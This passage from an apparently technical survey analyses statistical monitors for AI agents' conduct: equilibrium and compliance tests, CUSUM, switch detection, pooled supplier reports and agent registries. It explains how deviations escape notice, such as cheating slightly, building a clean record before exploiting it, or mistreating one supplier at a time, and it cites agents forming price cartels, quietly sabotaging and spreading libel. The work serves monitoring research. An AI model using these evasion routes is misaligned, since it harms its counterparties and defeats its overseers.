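The observer turns each $X_t$ into a multiplier, $1 - \lambda X_t$, where $\lambda$ is a stake between 0 and 1. In equilibrium the multiplier averages at most 1, so it is an e-value, like the bets in the previous section. The evidence after $t$ rounds is the running product

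$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \lambda X_s).$$

If the player forgoes at least $\eta$ per round on average, the stake $\lambda = \eta$ makes the evidence grow fastest in the worst case. The observer usually doesn't know $\eta$, so Gauthier and colleagues average the products over all stakes from 0 to 1, which preserves the guarantee against false alarms.

The observer keeps one product for each player and each action, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches

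$$b = \frac{\text{number of hypotheses}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With two players and two actions each, there are four hypotheses, so $\alpha = 0.05$ gives a threshold of 80. If a player forgoes $\eta$ per round, the expected time to an alarm is at most

$$\frac{12\left(\ln b + \ln(4/\eta) + \ln(3/2)\right)}{\eta^2}.$$

For $b = 80$ and $\eta = 0.2$, this upper bound is about 2,300 rounds, though the true delay may be much shorter. If the observer knows $\eta$ and chooses the stake accordingly, a second bound gives about 1,000 rounds.

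Simulations suggest that the general bound is very loose. In one, a player gave up 0.05 per round, and a test with a fixed stake of 0.1 and a threshold of 80 raised the alarm after about 911 rounds on average. The general bound for a deviation of that size is about 44,000 rounds, although it applies to the average over all stakes. At 40 dealings a week, the purchasing agent would take more than five months to complete even 911 rounds.

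Gauthier and colleagues checked the false-alarm guarantee on a game with two players and two actions each. They set $\alpha$ at 20%, but the test raised a false alarm in only three of 300 equilibrium runs (1%), each 4,000 rounds long. The low rate is partly due to the small stake of 0.05. With a stake of 0.4, the rate was 15%.

They then ran the game 300 times with both players slightly out of equilibrium, so that each could have gained about 0.033 per round by playing differently, to compare the standard rule with one that lets several weak signals support each other. The standard rule raises the alarm when one product reaches 20, and the other also raises it when two products reach 10. The second rule was never slower and on average 1.15 times as fast, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, whereas the standard rule limits the chance of any false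 flag.

### Why the equilibrium test flags a cooperator

The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when this test is applied to cooperation. Suppose the purchasing agent and a supplier each choose to be cooperative or aggressive in a single dealing, with these payoffs (the agent's first):

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent is aggressive** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

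The agent earns more by being aggressive whatever the supplier does, and the same is true for the supplier. Mutual aggression is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would earn more if they cooperated.

Now suppose the agent and the supplier cooperate in every dealing. The agent earns 0.6 each time but could have earned 1, so $X_t = -0.4$. With a stake of 0.4, each dealing multiplies the evidence by 1.16, and the product passes 80 after 30 dealings. The test then flags both of them for being honest.

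If the agent is aggressive instead, it earns 0.4 more than it would have by cooperating when the supplier is cooperative, and 0.2 more when the supplier is aggressive. $X_t$ is positive in both cases, so the evidence against the agent shrinks. The test will therefore never flag an agent that has been aggressive from the start, and if an agent turns aggressive after a cooperative spell, the evidence against it falls after the change.

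In some markets a regulator wants such a test, because sellers who cooperate with each other on prices are colluding against their customers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose auditing pricing algorithms by their regret, meaning how much more a seller could have earned with other prices. Low regret suggests that the seller is competing. An audit like this might detect the price-fixing cartels that Claude Fable 5 formed in Andon Labs' simulations, but it would also penalise a purchasing agent for being honest if lying were more profitable.

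Even for detecting collusion, it is a weak test to compare a seller's results with what it would have earned by always charging one price. Hartline and colleagues construct a market with two sellers where one manipulates the other's learning algorithm into keeping prices above the competitive level. Both sellers profit, yet in the long run neither would have done noticeably better with any single fixed price. They therefore use calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller chose. The basic equilibrium test uses the weaker comparison, though Gauthier and colleagues also describe a version that examines each chosen action separately.

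The equilibrium test can also flag players whose behaviour has not changed. In a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players, 15 chose evenly among the three actions and five played Rock 60% of the time. Most flags fell on the 15. They were no longer in equilibrium because the extra Rock meant they could have earned more by switching to Paper. Gauthier and colleagues regard this as correct, since the test is meant to detect missed gains, regardless of who caused them. The test would be of little use to a registry that wanted to know which agent had changed.

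### Cooperation between agents that meet again

In the example above, each dealing stands alone. If the same agents expect to meet again, cooperation can be an equilibrium, because an agent that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. A classic result called the Folk theorem makes this precise. Suppose each player will switch permanently to aggression as soon as the other departs from cooperation. Then cooperation is an equilibrium if

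$$\beta \geq \frac{1 - 0.6}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5,$$

where $\beta$ is the value a player places on a payoff in the next round relative to one now. The numerator is what it gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the best payoff and the payoff under mutual aggression.

This doesn't fix the equilibrium test, which compares payoffs one round at a time and ignores later retaliation. It also doesn't make cooperation the right standard. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each of them no worse off than under the punishment, and mutual aggression remains an equilibrium. One of these outcomes can be called correct only if the players have agreed on it.

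Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, start from such an agreement. The players settle on how often each will take each action, test one another's conduct against those rates, and punish for good once a test fails. The observer multiplies the evidence each round by

$$\frac{\text{the player's past frequency of the action it took}}{\text{the agreed probability of that action}},$$

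with a small adjustment so that no past frequency is zero. The observer therefore doesn't need to guess in advance how a player might deviate, and the chance of ever punishing an innocent player stays below a chosen limit.

The slower this test is, the more patient the players have to be. In the example, with a 5% chance of false punishment and an expected delay of 12 rounds, $\beta$ has to be about 0.95 instead of 0.5. A slow detector may therefore fail to deter cheating even if it always catches the cheat eventually.

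The guarantee on delay covers only players that deviate in the same way from the first round. A player can build up a good record and then exploit it, because its overall frequencies will still look normal for some time. Suppose the agreement allows 5% aggression and the threshold is 40. If the purchasing agent is aggressive in 40% of dealings from the start, reaching the threshold takes roughly ten dealings. If it behaves normally for 1,000 dealings before becoming aggressive at that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 85 more.

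Capitaine and colleagues offer an alternative that divides the rounds into blocks and tests each one separately. A player's earlier record can't hide deviations in a new block, and the method works against any pattern of deviation. But it no longer limits the overall chance of a false alarm. If each block has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest player has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 blocks.

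### The compliance test

Many games have a changing state. For example, a late delivery affects what happens in the next negotiation. Checking for equilibrium is then impractical, because the observer would have to work out how the whole future would have unfolded after every action not taken. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether a player follows a given target policy $\pi$, which states the probability of each action in each state. The observer compares it with a suspected alternative, $\pi^{(1)}$, by multiplying the evidence each round by the likelihood ratio

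$$E_t = \frac{\pi^{(1)}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action. If the player follows the target policy, this ratio averages exactly 1. For $n$ players, the alarm sounds when any player's product reaches $n/\alpha$.

The compliance test avoids the fault that the prisoner's dilemma exposed. If the target policy is to cooperate in 95% of dealings, an agent that does so passes, even though it could earn more by lying. If the agent instead turns aggressive in 40% of dealings, its behaviour produces evidence that it isn't following the policy.

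The policy can allow different rates of aggression in different states. Suppose it allows the purchasing agent to be aggressive in 2% of dealings with punctual suppliers and 17% of dealings with late ones. If a fifth of deliveries are late, the allowed overall rate is 5%. The suspected alternative is that the agent is aggressive in 40% of dealings, whether or not the supplier is late.

| Conduct | Supplier punctual | Supplier late |
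|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Evidence × 20 | Evidence × 2.35 |
| Cooperative | Evidence × 0.61 | Evidence × 0.72 |

Aggression towards a punctual supplier is therefore much stronger evidence of a policy breach than aggression towards a late one. If every supplier began to deliver late, the agent's overall rate of aggression could rise to 17% without breaking the policy, and the guarantee against false alarms would still hold.

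The expected delay for a player that follows the alternative from the start is at most

$$\frac{\ln b + C}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over states weighted by how often each occurs. $C$ is the most that a single action can change the logarithm of the evidence. The delay is thus roughly inversely proportional to the divergence. In the example, with $b = 20$, the bound is about eight dealings.

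This bound assumes that the deviation is already present when monitoring begins, so the test, like any that starts on the first day, loses evidence while the agent behaves well. Gauthier and colleagues distinguish the test from methods for detecting a change at an unknown time, such as CUSUM. An observer looking for a sudden change could use the same ratios in CUSUM or start a new bet at every interaction.

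The test also becomes very brittle if the target policy gives any action a probability of zero, because a single occurrence of that action would make the evidence against the agent infinite. That may be appropriate for an absolute ban, but a language-model judge sometimes labels honest conduct as aggressive, and one such error would make the test reject a compliant agent. The target probabilities should therefore describe the labels that a compliant agent would receive, including the judge's usual mistakes.

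### How small deviations escape

Gauthier and colleagues tested how the detection delay depends on the size of a deviation. In a soccer game on a 5 × 4 grid, an attacker tries to carry a ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. They computed an equilibrium policy for the attacker and smoothed it so that every action had a probability of at least 1%. Then, in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its moves, they made the attacker follow a timid policy that moved towards the goal much less often. They varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.5, with 150 trials at each value.

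The detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the deviation made detection take about four times as long. The theory predicts this, because for small $\varepsilon$ the divergence between the mixed policy and the target is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

The observer knew $\varepsilon$ in the soccer game but not in a predator-prey game on a 10 × 10 grid. The target policy there was a random walk, but one of the three predators chased the prey to an unknown extent. The observer averaged the evidence over five guesses for $\varepsilon$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the delay still followed the same pattern. In one sample run with $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the evidence passed the threshold of 20 after eight moves.

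Under this scaling, an agent that cheats a supplier half as often does half as much damage per dealing but takes four times as long to catch, so it does about twice as much damage before the alarm. Capitaine and colleagues accept small deviations because the agent gains little from them in each round, but its partners could still lose a lot over a long relationship.

### What the tests need to know

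Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium test needs the payoffs of actions the player didn't take. In a simple game, the observer can look them up. In a negotiation, a supplier would probably have answered a lie differently from an honest offer, so the observer can't use the supplier's reply to the honest offer to work out what the lie would have earned. The observer would need a model of how suppliers respond.

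A price auditor can estimate such payoffs from the rounds in which the seller tried other prices, if the seller varies its prices at random. The method in an earlier paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), essentially requires the seller to give every price some probability in every round, unless its algorithm is reliably good in its market. Hartline and colleagues drop this requirement by assuming the worst about prices that the seller never tries, so the seller passes only if its regret is low under every outcome the data allow.

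The payoffs also depend on private information. Hartline and colleagues show that colluding sellers can pass the audit if the auditor allows for costs far above the sellers' true costs, because a high price then looks competitive. A supplier doesn't know what a part is worth to the purchasing agent's owner, so it can't calculate the agent's payoffs.

The compliance test needs no payoffs, but it does need the target policy. Gauthier and colleagues describe removing either requirement as an open problem.

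The equilibrium test also assumes that the players' actions in each round are independent draws from the same fixed joint strategy. Agents that learn or retaliate against aggression violate this assumption. The compliance test's false-alarm guarantee is more robust because it requires only that the agent follow the target policy in each state. But the test's bound on detection delay assumes that a deviating agent sticks to one alternative policy, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts to being monitored.

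### Who could write a policy for a language-model agent

Computing a target policy is feasible for a game on a small grid, but a language-model agent can write any message, and nobody can assign a sensible probability to each one. Most existing proposals instead specify what the agent is allowed to do, but not how often it should do it.

In *Soteria* (2026), such rules are logical formulas about the agent's sequence of tool calls, such as a requirement that the agent look up a reservation before cancelling it. A similar rule for the purchasing agent could require that any rival quote it cites match one it has received. A single violation would prove a breach without a statistical test. However, the monitor would need to recognise a quote in ordinary prose and have access to the agent's correspondence with other suppliers, which only the owner normally has.

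*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adds conditions on the agent's surroundings. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, such as "if the supplier delivers, the agent pays". After a delivery, the contract stays open until the agent pays, because a late payment could still fulfil it. Such conditions could help distinguish an agent that fails to pay for a delivery from one that withholds payment because the supplier didn't deliver.

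*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that yes-or-no contracts suit language-model agents poorly because the agents' inputs and plans are only approximate. The probabilities in a probabilistic contract usually come from observed behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025) combines a handwritten definition of unsafe states with transition probabilities learned from the agent's past runs. It estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe and raises an alert if that chance falls too low. Although a person sets the standard for what counts as unsafe, the probabilities only describe past behaviour.

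The closest match to a target policy is in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which gives an agent a written contract and a reference distribution of actions from a session in which it complied. Its drift score is

$$D(t) = 0.6\,D_{\text{compliance}}(t) + 0.4\,D_{\text{distributional}}(t),$$

with the default weights. The compliance term measures how far the agent breaks its written rules. The distributional term measures how much its recent mix of actions differs from the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

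The distributional term might barely register the change in the purchasing agent. If the actions are the labels "cooperative" and "aggressive", the jump from 5% to 40% gives a value of about 0.14, using base-2 logarithms, and adds less than 0.06 to the score. If the actions are tool calls, it adds nothing, because the agent's use of tools hasn't changed. Detection would have to rely mostly on the written rules. The reference distribution also has the same problems as a fixed historical baseline, including the need for a session already known to be compliant.

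In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each owner defines a "behavioural constitution" for its agent and signs every version cryptographically, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. Owners know what they want from their agents, but the rules they write may be unfair to others. For example, if an owner allows its agent to bluff about rival quotes, the agent can do so and still comply with its constitution.

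Suppliers could avoid this by agreeing on a standard with the owner, as the players in *Test-then-Punish* do. The agreement could define a few kinds of misconduct and set a ceiling for each, such as aggression in no more than 5% of dealings whatever the circumstances. It needn't assign a probability to every message. The multipliers of 8 and 0.63 from the previous section provide a valid test of that 5% limit.

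A ceiling is still much less sensitive to sudden changes than a record of the agent's own conduct. If the purchasing agent had been aggressive in only 1% of its dealings and suddenly rose to 5%, it would be aggressive five times as often as before and still be within the agreement.

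## What other agents can notice

Suppliers who had agreed on such a ceiling would still have to notice when the agent broke it, and each sees only a small part of its conduct. Suppose the purchasing agent has 40 dealings a week, four with each of ten suppliers. After 25 weeks, each supplier has a record of 100 dealings. If five of those dealings were aggressive, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%.

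If the agent then becomes aggressive in 40% of its dealings with everyone, CUSUM needs about 12 dealings to detect the change. An observer with all the records sees that many in about two days. A single supplier takes three weeks to see that many, and in that time the agent is aggressive about 48 times across its dealings with everyone.

A supplier also sees only its own payoffs and the messages it receives. If the agent claims that a rival has quoted less, the supplier can't check. It also can't tell whether a change in the agent's behaviour comes from a new model, new orders from the owner or a hijacking.

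If the agent singles out one supplier, that supplier can detect the change sooner than someone monitoring the combined record. When the agent becomes aggressive towards one supplier and treats the other nine as before, its overall rate rises only from 5% to 8.5%. CUSUM takes about 450 dealings, or 11 weeks of the combined record, to detect even a rise to 10%. The mistreated supplier sees the full jump to 40% in its own dealings and can detect it in three weeks.

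### Opponents that switch strategy

Computer scientists have studied the supplier's problem in repeated games, where they call the other player the opponent even if the two could cooperate. In some games, a player that doesn't adapt when its opponent changes falls short of the best achievable result by an amount proportional to the game's length (DiGiovanni, 2021).

Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, present an algorithm for such a player, called DriftER. It works as follows:

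1. The player explores for a fixed number of rounds and learns a model of how the opponent responds in each situation.
2. It computes the strategy that earns the most against that model and starts to play it.
3. In each round it predicts the opponent's next move and then marks the prediction right or wrong.
4. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. If the upper end of the interval has risen $n$ rounds in a row, the player declares a switch and returns to step 1.

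A wrong prediction always raises the upper end of this interval and a right one always lowers it. Step 4 therefore amounts to waiting for $n$ wrong predictions in a row. If an unchanged opponent surprises the player in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, the chance that the next $n$ predictions all fail is at most $\varepsilon^n$. To keep this below $\delta$, the player needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln \varepsilon}.$$

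Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use an $n$ of this form in their theorem that DriftER detects a switch with probability $1-\delta$. The calculation limits the chance of a false alarm at any one moment, but not the number of false alarms over a long record or the delay in detecting a real switch.

A supplier dealing with the purchasing agent could always predict cooperation and raise an alarm after three aggressive dealings in a row. At the normal 5% rate of aggressive dealings, this would cause a false alarm about once every 8,400 dealings. After a jump to 40%, detection would take about 24 dealings, twice as long as with CUSUM, because a single cooperative dealing resets the count.

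In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues used Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which brokers bid for electricity. The opponent bid up to a limit of 20 for the first 100 time slots, then up to 34 for the remaining 150. The learner could bid 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, so three of its bids could beat the opponent's at first, but only 35 could after the change.

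Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33.2 time slots to detect the switch. MDP-CL, an older algorithm that compares an old model of the opponent with a new one at fixed intervals, took 85.0. DriftER's delays also varied less (a standard deviation of 13.6, compared with 55.0 for MDP-CL), and its predictions were right more often (67.6% of the time, compared with 57.6%).

Faster detection didn't clearly lead to higher profits. DriftER earned 253 and its opponent 229, while MDP-CL earned 261 and its opponent 254. When the opponent's bids varied at random around each limit, DriftER earned 256 to its opponent's 229, and MDP-CL earned 260 to its opponent's 306. DriftER did better relative to its opponent than MDP-CL did, but it earned no more than MDP-CL. The differences between the two algorithms' earnings were much smaller than the variation between runs. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report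 no false-alarm rate for either algorithm. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (2017) gives the full account of DriftER and also includes tests on the prisoner's dilemma.

DriftER is for a player that wants to earn as much as possible against its current opponent. A supplier also wants to know whether the agent has started to cheat it. Giving in may be the best response to a bully, but a supplier that relearns the agent's behaviour will then treat bullying as normal, so the supplier should keep the old model for comparison. The algorithm BPR+ stores old models, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), but it does so to recognise an opponent that returns to an earlier strategy.

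The survey also notes that DriftER and MDP-CL both assume the opponent stays the same while the player is learning. At four dealings a week, a learning phase of 25 rounds would take a supplier more than six weeks. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) reports that its learner needs several episodes to estimate how cooperative the opponent is, and that the opponent may have changed again by the time the learner has adjusted. The learner still earned more on average than one that always cooperated.

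One way to avoid relearning is to prepare for a fixed set of strategies in advance. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a player that does this. The player assumes that its opponent is following one strategy from the set, and gives each of the opponent's actions an error of $1-p$, where $p$ is the action's probability under that strategy. If the opponent should cooperate 95% of the time, each cooperative act has an error of 0.05 and each aggressive act 0.95. The average error is 0.095 under normal behaviour and 0.41 when 40% of acts are aggressive. The player keeps a running total of the errors, which decays so that ordinary errors don't build up. When the total passes a threshold, the player switches to its prepared response to the most probable strategy in the set.

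This measure fails for an agent whose normal behaviour is evenly mixed. If the agent is normally aggressive half the time, every act adds an error of 0.5, and the average stays the same even if the agent starts acting aggressively every time. The player also has no suitable response to a strategy outside the prepared set.

The opponent may also model the player. In experiments reported in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), methods that could recognise only fixed strategies failed against an opponent that reasoned about the player. A method that allowed for such reasoning quickly identified both kinds of opponent.

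Finally, some changes never show in ordinary play. If a supplier always accepts the purchasing agent's first offer, the agent has no reason to threaten it, so the supplier won't learn that the agent has become more willing to make threats. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this "shadowing". They propose that the player keep making occasional exploratory moves after it has found its best strategy. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) prove that R-max#, an algorithm that explores in this way, will detect a switch and learn a new model within a finite number of interactions. But a supplier that explores by refusing reasonable offers may provoke the aggression it is trying to detect.

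### Pooling reports

Suppliers can learn more by sharing information. If the purchasing agent tells one supplier that another has quoted 80 dollars when it actually quoted 90, the two suppliers can detect the lie only by combining what they know. However, competitors who exchange quotes may break competition law, so they might need an intermediary.

Pooling is also open to abuse, because a supplier may report aggression that never happened, for example to drive the agent towards a competitor's customers or to punish it for buying elsewhere. If one of the ten suppliers reports every dealing as aggressive while the agent behaves normally, the reported rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. With two such suppliers it reaches 24%, above the rate of about 18% at which CUSUM's false alarms become routine.

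An early design, which Hegde and Singh (2018) set out in *Alert-BDI*, weights each report by the reputation of the agent that makes it. If reporter $i$ has reputation $R_i$ and gives agent $j$ a rating of $b_{ij}$, the combined rating is

$$B_j = \sum_i R_i\, b_{ij}.$$

Each agent collects such ratings of truthfulness and responsiveness (willingness to answer other agents) from a selected group of neighbours. Two thresholds then sort agents into four threat levels.

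| | Truthful | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsive** | Cooperative | Noxious |
| **Unresponsive** | Suspicious | Malicious |

A purchasing agent that made threats but never lied would count as cooperative. The sum also isn't divided by the total weight, so an agent with more reporters gets a higher rating for the same conduct. Hegde and Singh select reporters partly by whether their peers confirm their reports, so colluding agents could confirm one another's. Hegde and Singh didn't test the design in an experiment.

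Weighting can follow more directly from how likely a reporter is to lie. Suppose a supplier is honest with probability $w$ and otherwise accuses the agent in every dealing. One accusation then multiplies the evidence for a jump from 5% to 40% by

$$\frac{0.40\,w + (1-w)}{0.05\,w + (1-w)}.$$

This is 8 for a supplier that is certainly honest, 3.2 if $w = 0.9$ and only 1.3 if $w = 0.5$.

An observer should give much more weight to accusations from several suppliers than to repeated accusations from one, because a supplier that lied once has probably lied every time. If $w = 0.9$ and four suppliers each make one accusation, the evidence is multiplied by about 100. If one supplier makes all four in a row, it is multiplied by only about 1.2, since an honest supplier would rarely see four aggressive dealings in a row.

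That rule's factor of 100 is correct only if the four suppliers are independent, and suppliers who collude look exactly like independent ones. The agent can also exploit the rule by mistreating one supplier at a time. If an alarm requires complaints from at least three suppliers, two liars can't trigger it, but the agent can likewise mistreat two suppliers indefinitely without setting it off.

An accuser may also have provoked the conduct it reports. Under the policy discussed earlier, the purchasing agent may be aggressive in 2% of dealings with punctual suppliers and 17% of dealings with late ones. A supplier that always delivers late could truthfully report a rate of 17%, more than three times the agent's overall 5%. Weighting reports by honesty doesn't correct this, because the report is accurate, so the observer also needs to know what the supplier did before the agent became aggressive.

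When only one supplier complains about an agent, the supplier may be lying, it may have provoked the agent, or the agent may be treating it worse than other suppliers. A transcript signed by both sides could often show which explanation is right, but it would reveal prices and other details that both sides may want to keep private. Acting on a complaint without investigating it risks isolating an innocent agent.

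### Asking agents before they compare notes

*POIROT* tests how well agents identify a faulty colleague and whether discussion helps. After a failure in the full protocol, each agent reviews its own conduct and its colleagues', reads the others' reports, questions them, and then votes privately on which component was at fault. *POIROT* compares this protocol with versions that omit some steps and with a single language model that reads the whole record.

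The tests used three language models and three sets of failures. One set contains 121 logs from groups of two to four agents. Another simulates a rehabilitation clinic with faults in agents, equipment and people. The third simulates a trading firm with 12 agents. In each run of the trading firm, the researchers made one agent misbehave, for example by inventing a corporate scandal or reporting made-up earnings. The table shows how often each method identified that agent.

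| Model | Single evaluator | Votes after self-review | Votes after reading all reports | Votes after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Agents did best when they reviewed the session and voted without seeing one another's reports. This version beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and data across the three sets of failures, and eight of those differences were significant.

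Sharing the reports reduced accuracy so much in the trading firm because most agents mentioned the same harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from after the simulated date. When voting alone, an agent usually named the component it considered most at fault, which was normally the real culprit. After reading that many other agents had flagged the analyst who used the feed, agents added that analyst to their votes. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes named both the culprit and an innocent component. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Questioning made the votes more varied again, but it didn't restore the accuracy of separate voting.

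This suggests that an intermediary should collect every supplier's report before sharing any of them. If it publishes complaints as they arrive, suppliers who read the early ones could blame a purchasing agent with one conspicuous but harmless habit for an unrelated problem. Suppliers can be influenced in this way without being dishonest, so it can happen even when they all have excellent reputations.

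The method had trouble with an agent that appeared to be doing its job. One fault made the researcher assigned to argue for an investment quietly undermine the case, and the full protocol identified this culprit in only three of 51 runs. That is worrying for the purchasing agent, which might remain polite and buy the right parts while lying about rival quotes. In the clinic, when a patient's parent was at fault for pressing the team to exceed the treatment limits, agents using the two GPT-OSS models correctly blamed the parent in only five of 100 trials, compared with 31 of 50 for DeepSeek.

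These accuracies are not detection rates. The agents voted after a session in which something had gone wrong, so the tests don't show how often they would accuse another agent when nothing was wrong. The final count also used the true number of culprits to decide how many components to name, while the single evaluator could name any number or none, so the comparison may favour the agents somewhat. The agents also had logs of the shared session, which is much more than a supplier sees. Voting after a self-review used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single evaluator where token use is fully recorded, and the full protocol used up to 111 times as many.

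Agents sometimes warn each other without a protocol. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memories and a shared chat server. In one case during the study, the agents warned one another about a request to look through their configuration files. But the suspect was a human, and the agents were reacting to a single request rather than a change in a long record of conduct.

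The same study describes agents spreading libel about someone within their community. A channel that carries useful warnings can carry false accusations just as well, and one case of each isn't enough to show which is more common.

### Judging a group by its own average

A group of agents can also look for members that behave unlike the rest. The rule described earlier, for example, flags any agent whose score is more than $k$ standard deviations above the group's average. Misbehaving agents raise this threshold, which makes them all harder to detect. Statisticians call this effect masking.

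Suppose ten purchasing agents have each been aggressive in 5% of dealings, and one of them jumps to 40%. The average becomes 8.5% and the standard deviation 10.5 points. A rule with $k = 3$ therefore sets its threshold at

$$8.5 + 3 \times 10.5 = 40\%.$$

The agent is exactly at the threshold, not above it, so the rule doesn't flag it. The agent can never get above the threshold, because even if it were aggressive in every dealing, the average would be 14.5%, the standard deviation 28.5 points and the threshold 100%.

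*BE-CTDE* contains the proof of the limit on flags mentioned earlier. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s score minus the average, so that all the $x_i$ add up to zero and their squares add up to $n\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the rule flags $F$ agents. Each of them has $x_i > k\sigma$, so together they add up to some $a > Fk\sigma$, and the other $n-F$ agents must add up to $-a$. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when every member of a group has the same value. Therefore

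$$n\sigma^2 \;\geq\; \frac{a^2}{F} + \frac{a^2}{n-F} \;=\; \frac{a^2\,n}{F(n-F)} \;>\; \frac{k^2\sigma^2 F n}{n-F}.$$

Dividing by $n\sigma^2$ and rearranging gives

$$F < \frac{n}{1+k^2}.$$

With ten agents and $k = 3$, $F$ must be less than 1, so the rule can never flag any agent. It needs a group of at least eleven to flag one. This result holds however the scores are distributed, so collecting more data on each agent doesn't help.

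A smaller $k$ raises the limit but also makes false alarms more likely. With $k = 1.5$, the value used in the experiments, the rule can flag at most 9 of 32 agents or 39 of 128. It therefore could not flag more than half of the adversaries at once when they made up five-eighths of the agents.

*BE-CTDE* tries to make up for this by repeating the check. In its simulations, agents find their way across a grid while adversaries block paths or occupy other agents' goals. All the agents, including the adversaries, help train a shared policy. An agent loses a deposit each time the rule flags it, and its influence on the policy shrinks with its balance. With five adversaries among eight agents, all the honest agents reached their goals in 94% to 100% of test episodes, compared with 90% to 95% when the system recorded flags without penalties. The experiments don't show how much this modest gain would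 vary if the training were repeated. The adversaries also behaved in obvious ways, and the threat model excludes collusion and fake identities.

The observer can reduce masking by leaving the agent under examination out of the average and standard deviation. In the example, the other nine agents are all at 5%, so an agent at 40% stands out. But if two agents jump to 40%, each raises the average and standard deviation used to judge the other. Each is then only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average of the other nine, and a rule with $k = 3$ misses both. The median is more robust, because if fewer than half of the agents change, it stays within the range of the others' scores.

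However, most of the agents may change together. Suppose an observer compares 1,200 purchasing agents, and a faulty update makes 700 of them aggressive. A rule with $k = 3$ could flag at most 119 agents at once. If the 700 all had the same high score and the other 500 the same low one, even a rule with $k = 1$ would flag nobody. Using the median wouldn't help either, because it would be an aggressive agent's score, and the 500 agents that had stayed cooperative would look like the exceptions.

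## What a registry can notice

A registry that keeps a separate record for each agent can avoid this last failure by comparing each of the 1,200 agents with its own past. Suppose it runs the CUSUM detector described earlier on each agent's 40 dealings a week. While every agent behaves normally, the detector raises a false alarm about once every 7,000 dealings, or about seven times a week across the whole group. After the faulty update, most of the 700 changed agents would set off alarms within days, and nearly all of the other 500 would not.

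A registry can notice a sudden change in an agent's behaviour because it ties every report to a lasting identity and collects reports from all of the agent's peers. The registry's operator may also be able to retest an agent after listing it, warn its peers or delist it. Existing designs give registries these powers to very different degrees.

### From a signed report to a delisting

ERC-8004, whose feedback records came up earlier, keeps its registries on public blockchains, which are shared databases that no single operator controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it as a draft standard in August 2025. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, sets out these steps:

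1. An owner registers an agent and receives a token with a unique number. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
2. When the agent accepts a task, it signs a permission for the client to give feedback. The permission has an expiry date and a limit on the number of reports.
3. The client posts a score from 0 to 100. It can add tags and a link to a file with more details, such as proof of payment.
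4. Anyone can look up how many scores an agent has and what they average, either for all clients or for a chosen few.

The permission keeps strangers from posting scores, but it also lets the agent choose who may rate it, so an agent that intends to cheat can decline to sign. The steps also assume that the agent does the work, but the purchasing agent is a customer. Its suppliers could rate it only if it signed a permission for each of them.

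ERC-8004 also has a registry for independent checks. A validator examines a piece of work and posts a result from 0 to 100. Only the agent's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can request a check, so a supplier that suspects a change can't request a new one.

On Ethereum, clients can withdraw their own scores and anyone can attach a response to a score, but nobody can delist an agent. Any warnings would have to come from services that other people may build on the public data.

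*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, does include this last step. Once someone has confirmed that an agent is misbehaving, a "trust registry" must revoke its identity, which also revokes any agents working under its authority. Anyone dealing with the agent must look up the revocation, and may rely on a stored copy of the list up to 24 hours old for critical uses and up to seven days old for others. In seven days, the purchasing agent would complete another 40 dealings and be aggressive in about 16 of them.

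A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. The false accusations discussed in the previous section could therefore all have valid signatures.

### Why an average hides a sudden change

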